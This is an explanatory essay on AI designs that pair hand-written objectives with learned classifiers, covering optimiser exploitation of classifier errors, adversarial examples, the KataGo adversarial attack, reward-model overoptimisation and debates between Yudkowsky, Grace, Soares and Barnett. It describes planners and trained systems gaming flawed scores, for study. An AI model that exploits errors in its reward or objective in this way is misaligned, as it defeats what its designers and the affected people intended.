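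A written goal such as "keep people safe" needs a definition of "person" in terms of what the robot senses. Writing that definition in pixels is the same task as writing a rule for "cat". The engineer can avoid that task by using a trained classifier to determine what counts as a person, and writing only the formula that uses the classifier's output.

### A written objective with learned terms

Suppose a delivery robot has three trained parts. One turns camera pictures into a list of numbers z that describes the situation. A second, the world model f, predicts the next list if the robot takes action a. A third, the classifier h, gives the probability that the robot is hitting a person in situation z. People write the planner and the cost it tries to keep low:

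zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

cost = Σₜ [1 + 1,000,000 · h(zₜ)]

Each second of travel adds 1 to a route's penalty, and each possible collision adds a million times its probability. The planner runs many possible routes through the world model and picks the one with the lowest penalty. If a quiet street takes 300 seconds and its collision probabilities add up to 0.00001, its penalty is 310. If a route past a school takes 240 seconds and its collision probabilities add up to 0.0002, its penalty is 440, so the robot takes the quiet street.

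Anyone can read this objective, and a city council could change it without retraining anything. If it cut the penalty from a million to 100,000, the costs would be 301 and 260, and the robot would go past the school. But the formula depends on the accuracy of h. If the classifier fails to recognise children in carnival costumes and the school route's total drops to 0.00001, that route costs 250 and the robot drives towards the children it should avoid, even though the written goal hasn't changed.

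Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016) describes this division of labour as the engineer's perspective. A machine built to make paperclips might use a neural network to recognise them, while its drive to make more would come from something closer to normal programming. The post contrasts this with a biologist's perspective. Brains use similar cells for perception and motivation, so networks that can perceive may need only small changes to produce human-like desires. On that view, a machine could learn right and wrong much as a child learns "bird", by generalising well from a few labelled cases.

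Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a version of the engineer's design in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the finished recogniser into more intelligent machines as their basic source of reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, objected in 2003 that a drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would also satisfy such a recogniser. The design would seem to work until the machine had the power to make them. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) preserves the exchange.

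Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. But the planner's cleverness doesn't improve a recogniser that engineers fixed at an earlier stage. A superintelligent planner could know that a smiley face is not a person and still produce smiley faces, because the hard-wired recogniser gives them a high score. If the recogniser goes on learning instead, someone has to decide what evidence corrects it. Hibbard revised his plan in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then manufacture things that resemble people agreeing.

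Yudkowsky also made a more general argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort those forms into smiles and everything else. Any training set is consistent with a huge number of these ways. But like the similar argument about trained goals, this would equally imply that AlexNet couldn't learn to classify images, which it did. Yudkowsky also dismissed the idea of training a network on winning and losing chess moves, but programs now learn to evaluate positions from played games.

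His argument was stronger for cases that no training set contains. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help anyone judge the case of Terri Schiavo, a woman with severe brain damage whose feeding tube American courts allowed doctors to remove in 2005. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people labelling the pictures would never have had to think about it. The boundary of a category like "person to be kept alive" depends partly on moral judgements that people have not yet made, which is mostly not true of a category like "tabby cat".

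### How selection favours errors

A classifier with a low average error can still mislead a planner, because the planner looks for the option with the highest score. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner uses only the score, whose standard deviation is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The scores here have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best score among 1,000 options averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have the same spread, so each contributes about 2.3 of that on average, even though the average error over all the options is zero. For an error with standard deviation σ, its share of the winning score is σ² / (1 + σ²), which is only 8% when σ is 0.3.

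This is harmless if the planner only needs a good choice. An option worth 2.3 is much better than a random one, which is worth 0 on average, though choosing by true value would yield 3.24. Searching more options even helps, and with a million of them the winner's true value averages 3.4.

The overestimate stops being harmless when somebody relies on the score itself. For example, a rule that lets the robot act only if an option scores above 4 would usually approve the highest-scoring option, even though its true value is well below 4.

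Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose a fault in the classifier also gives 20 extra points to one option in 100,000. A planner that searches 1,000 options has only a 1% chance of meeting one of these, and the true value of its choice still averages about 2.3. A search of a million options meets about ten, and the planner almost always picks one of them, so the true value of its choice averages only about 1. The longer search therefore gives the worse result here, and a test on a few thousand options would probably have missed the fault. If the fault mainly raised the scores of disastrous options, the longer search would pick a disastrous one.

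In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this. If extreme errors are rare enough and independent of the true value, stronger selection keeps raising the true value. If they are more common, selection can raise the score without limit while the true value hardly improves. Extreme errors seemed to be rare enough in the open reward models they examined, but a test on ordinary answers can't show which errors a search will find. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected answers more strongly with a small model, the score the large model gave those answers first rose and then fell.

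Such errors can be hard to find, as the Go program KataGo shows. Its goal is exact and its tree search is written by hand, but a trained network evaluates the positions. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was stronger than any human, mostly by luring it into misjudging groups of stones that formed a ring. An amateur learned the method and won with it too. Millions of practice games had not removed the error, because hardly anyone plays that way.

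### Adversarial examples

People who search for errors in an image classifier find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered pictures that fool it. Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight. An attacker uses the same calculus to find how the loss changes with each pixel, then nudges every pixel in the direction that makes the classifier's answer worse.

Take a linear classifier that multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every number changes at random by one brightness level out of 255, the effects mostly cancel out and the score typically changes by about 0.015. If each number changes in the direction of its weight, the effects add up:

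150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9

In a logistic classifier, that multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 365. The deliberate change is almost 400 times as effective as a random one of the same size, so random sampling would practically never find it. A planner that follows the gradient of its own classifier can therefore reach far larger errors than the planner in the calculation with 1,000 options, which was assumed to draw its options at random.

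*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on whether researchers can remove such errors, describes an experiment in which testing failed to reveal them. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million new points. Yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most directions, and a search found points on one sphere that the network assigned to the other.

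The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training picture x with label y, an algorithm first looks for the permitted change δ that does the most harm, and training then adjusts the weights θ against that worst case:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ no bigger than ε ]

Aleksander Madry and colleagues applied this to handwritten digits. Fooling the new network took larger changes, and many of these made sense to people, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues later searched for changes to photographs that would fool robust networks. They limited the changes to a size of 30, on a measure by which two ImageNet pictures typically differ by 130. These changes also affected what people reported seeing when they viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

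These results bear on a disagreement from 2018 that the essay recounts. Yudkowsky expected that gradient descent would always leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, and that no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip experiment, guessed that adversarial training would make a large enough network robust, given enough data. The essay leans cautiously towards Christiano's view.

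Progress since then has been slow. In 2024 a classifier trained by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues labelled 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. They estimated that people would also reach only about that level, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

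All of this concerns small changes to pictures that already have labels. A planner poses a broader problem because it can propose situations unlike anything in the training set. Nobody can list the permitted changes to a plan for a whole city, and nobody has the correct labels for the results. Gaziv's experiment also suggests that human judges make exploitable errors, so asking them for more labels would not remove every error.

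### The dispute over faces

The people who worry most about AI have long argued that a small omission in a written goal could ruin the outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine given every human value except a desire for variety might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people leave out whole components when they write from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Networks that learn from examples don't make this kind of mistake. The website thispersondoesnotexist.com shows photographs of invented people, and almost none of their faces look obviously wrong. Grace suggested that a machine might carry out her values better than she does if it learned them as well as networks have learned faces. She also asked for an example of a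 goal very close to a human one that would still be a disaster, because she could not think of any.

Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, answered on Twitter that she should wake him when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Several people objected that face generators don't produce maximally facelike images. They turn random numbers into typical faces, and setting all those numbers to zero, the middle of their range, gives an ordinary portrait. To get a bizarre picture, someone has to adjust an image's pixels to maximize a classifier's score for "face".

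Both descriptions are correct, but they apply to different machines. Grace's evidence concerns a network that produces typical examples, and it is good evidence that learning doesn't leave out the nose. Soares was thinking of a planner that searches for whatever its classifier scores highest, and that kind of search does yield bizarre pictures. Even brains seem to have this weakness. Neuroscientists searching for pictures that strongly activate face-selective cells in monkeys have found some that people don't consider very face-like.

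Some systems fall between these extremes. Many picture generators combine a score for matching the request with a preference for typical pictures, just as OpenAI penalised InstructGPT for answers that had become too unlikely. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a simple version in which a planner chooses at random from the best-scoring 1% of ordinary options. In the earlier example with a million options, this planner's choices have an average true value of about 1.9, compared with about 1 for the planner that takes the top score, and it picks a faulty option only once in a thousand times. However, it never does much better than the best ordinary options, which is a serious limit when the goal is to find something new, such as a cancer drug.

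Grace describes a machine that tidies a house with hardly any search, using a vast number of reflexes such as "if in the hallway, move north". Such a machine could be useful and would not tend to find strange ways to tidy the house. But someone or something still has to choose the reflexes, and if training does, the search for high scores happens during training.

Labels for faces are also more reliable than labels for values. People recognise faces almost perfectly. They are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well, so a network that learned their judgements exactly would learn their mistakes too.

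### Costs, drives and specifications

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks AlexNet built on, set out a design with a written goal at its centre. Perception and the world model are learned. An "intrinsic cost" module is hard-wired, and training cannot change it. A second, trainable module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so the machine doesn't have to simulate everything to the end. The total cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

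C(s) = Σ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

The ICs are the hard-wired costs, the TCs are the learned ones, and u and v are their weights. The machine searches for actions that keep C low. LeCun expects engineers to add guardrails to the hard-wired costs, for example against waving a knife when people are near. A cost for a low battery needs only a voltmeter, but a cost that depends on whether people are near has to take its input from the learned perception, so the search can select for errors in that perception, as it could with the delivery robot's classifier.

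The planning half of the design works on a small scale. In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, presented V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. A user gives the system a photograph of the desired result. The system tries out movements of a robot arm in the world model and picks those whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. People wrote the formula for "closest", but it compares lists of numbers, and what those numbers represent was learned in training. The experiments did not test a guardrail.

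Steven Byrnes describes the brain as having innate drives and a learned model of the world. On his account, the drives can't refer to the learned concepts directly, because those concepts form after birth and in no fixed place. Instead, crude innate detectors occasionally supply a signal, and learned circuits come to predict that signal from whatever the animal is thinking about. A gosling, for example, is born ready to follow roughly the first large moving thing it sees, and then learns to recognise that thing in detail, so its genome doesn't need to describe a goose. But a crude detector can also attach a drive to the wrong object, as when goslings that hatched near the zoologist Konrad Lorenz followed him.

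A programmer could in principle write a reward function of this kind in fairly little code. Byrnes hopes to work out which innate reactions make people care about each other and write something similar for machines. Nobody has finished that work, and no machine with such drives has shown anything like human kindness. Animals evolved this design, and in humans its results vary from one person to the next.

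Guaranteed safe AI requires more than a good objective. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that people can check. The system can be an opaque trained network because the guarantee doesn't depend on understanding it.

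Engineers have done this for small networks with named inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Its 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, took inputs such as the distance, angle and speed of the other aircraft. A specification could require, for instance, that the system not report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead. The researchers proved that several such properties held for every input in the stated range, and found inputs that violated others.

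That proof would not work for a system that relies on camera images. "Distance below 500 metres" is a condition on one input, but no one can write a condition that identifies every picture of a child. An engineer can prove that a robot stops whenever its classifier detects a child, but needs separate evidence that the classifier detects children reliably. The proof also depends on an accurate model of the world. For aircraft, most of that model comes from physics. For the effects of an action on people's health or politics, nobody has a model accurate enough to support a proof, and a learned model would reintroduce the errors that the proof was meant to rule out.

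### Reward functions written by a language model

People are often bad at writing reward functions even when every term has an exact definition. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not the best possible. Eureka gives this job to a language model, GPT-4, in four steps:

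1. People supply a sentence describing the task, the part of the simulator's code that lists its variables, and a fitness function that measures success.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as Python code, and a simulated robot trains on each one that runs.
3. The program picks the reward function whose robot has the highest fitness, and reports to GPT-4 how each term in it changed during training.
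4. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions based on the best one. The program repeats this for five rounds, and starts the whole process afresh five times.

Each task therefore uses up to 400 reward functions. One of them, for a robot hand that has to turn an object, had the form

reward = 0.5 · rotation + 0.3 · closeness − 0.2 · spin penalty

The rotation term was exp(−20d), where d measures how far the object is from the desired angle. GPT-4 later changed the 20 to 30. At d = 0.05 this lowers the term from 0.37 to 0.22, so a small error in the angle reduces the robot's reward more. GPT-4 also added the spin penalty, which applies only above a certain speed. A programmer can follow and dispute each of these choices.

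Eureka's rewards did better than those written by the tasks' expert designers on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, and the average improvement was 52%. People had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to the experts' rewards, so the settings favoured the experts, if anyone. But Eureka selected its rewards with the same fitness function that was used to compare them with the experts' rewards. With Eureka's rewards and a series of harder and harder exercises, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen, which hand-written rewards had not achieved. In 2024 the same group used a similar method to train a real robot dog to balance on a yoga ball.

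Eureka is good evidence that AI systems can write the code of a reward function, but we learn little from it about where goals come from. People still wrote the fitness function, which for the 20 two-handed tasks recorded only success or failure. GPT-4 wrote reward functions to guide learning towards a goal that people had already defined. That goal was easy to define because the simulator provides the exact positions of the object and the fingertips. In a real kitchen, a trained network would have to estimate those positions.

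| Design | What people or a language model write | What is learned | Demonstrated by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's cost modules | Basic costs, planner | Perception, world model, prediction of later costs | Robot arms that match a photograph, without guardrails |
| Byrnes's innate drives | Reward function with crude detectors | World model, links from its concepts to the drives | Only in animals |
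| Guaranteed safe AI | Specification, verifier, as much of the world model as possible | The system itself | Small networks with named inputs |
| Eureka | Reward function (language model), fitness function (people) | The robot's controller | 29 simulated tasks |

### The formal view after deep learning

MIRI saw writing the goal as the central problem. Its 2015 post *MIRI's Approach* asks how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. "Diamond" has an exact definition, carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so specifying it raises no ethical questions. MIRI argued that nobody could write the program even with this definition. With unlimited computing power, a machine could search every possible program for a model that predicts its sensor readings. But the model would be opaque, so the machine couldn't count the diamonds in a predicted future.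 If its model later described protons and electrons instead of atoms, the definition would no longer refer to anything in it.

The diamond example adds to the argument from AlexNet by showing that a goal about the world needs both a good definition and a part of the learned model that the definition can refer to. If a trained diamond detector replaced the count, the machine could raise its score by fooling the detector.

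In its technical agenda, MIRI compared specifying human values to recognising cats. Programming a rule for cats directly was "implausibly difficult", but a system could learn to identify them, and might learn human values in the same way. MIRI did not expect people to write out those values by hand, but it did want to specify formally how the machine learns what people value and how that knowledge comes to control its actions.

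When neural networks became the leading approach to AI, MIRI's researchers said that their work had never depended on AI being built from logic. In a comment on the 2016 Slate Star Codex post, Yudkowsky explained that they used logic to study one confusing problem at a time while setting the others aside. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, wrote in another comment that the institute was by then spending about half its time on an agenda closer to existing machine learning. He expected any new kind of AI to go beyond neural networks, not return to hand-written rules.

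Language models further challenge the formal view. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had treated two tasks as hard: writing down a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would, and getting a machine to care about it. GPT-4 could already answer most everyday questions about which outcomes are good, in words that anyone can read. So the first task looked much easier than MIRI had suggested, and Barnett thought its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic. With such a model, the hybrid design can be as short as one line of code that queries the model about how good an outcome is.

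Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble predicting human judgements, and that the difficulty was getting those judgements into its preferences. Another participant noted that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others answered that a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the machine's own reasoning. Barnett seems to be right that a usable description of ordinary human judgement arrived earlier than MIRI's researchers expected, and at least one of them conceded that language ability did. But the description is accurate only for the kinds of outcome people talk about. A planner that searched for whatever GPT-4 rates most highly would end up outside that range, just as a search for the picture that a classifier rates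 most face-like ends up with something that isn't a face.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were writing mainly about machines whose goals nobody had written. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training produces a tangle of alien drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that these would be catastrophic in a powerful enough system. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes this worry seriously but finds it less pressing than they do, especially for systems of intermediate ability, which might help people make later ones safe. The example with the rare fault gives that reply some support, because a planner that compared 1,000 options was nearly always fine, while one that compared a million was not.
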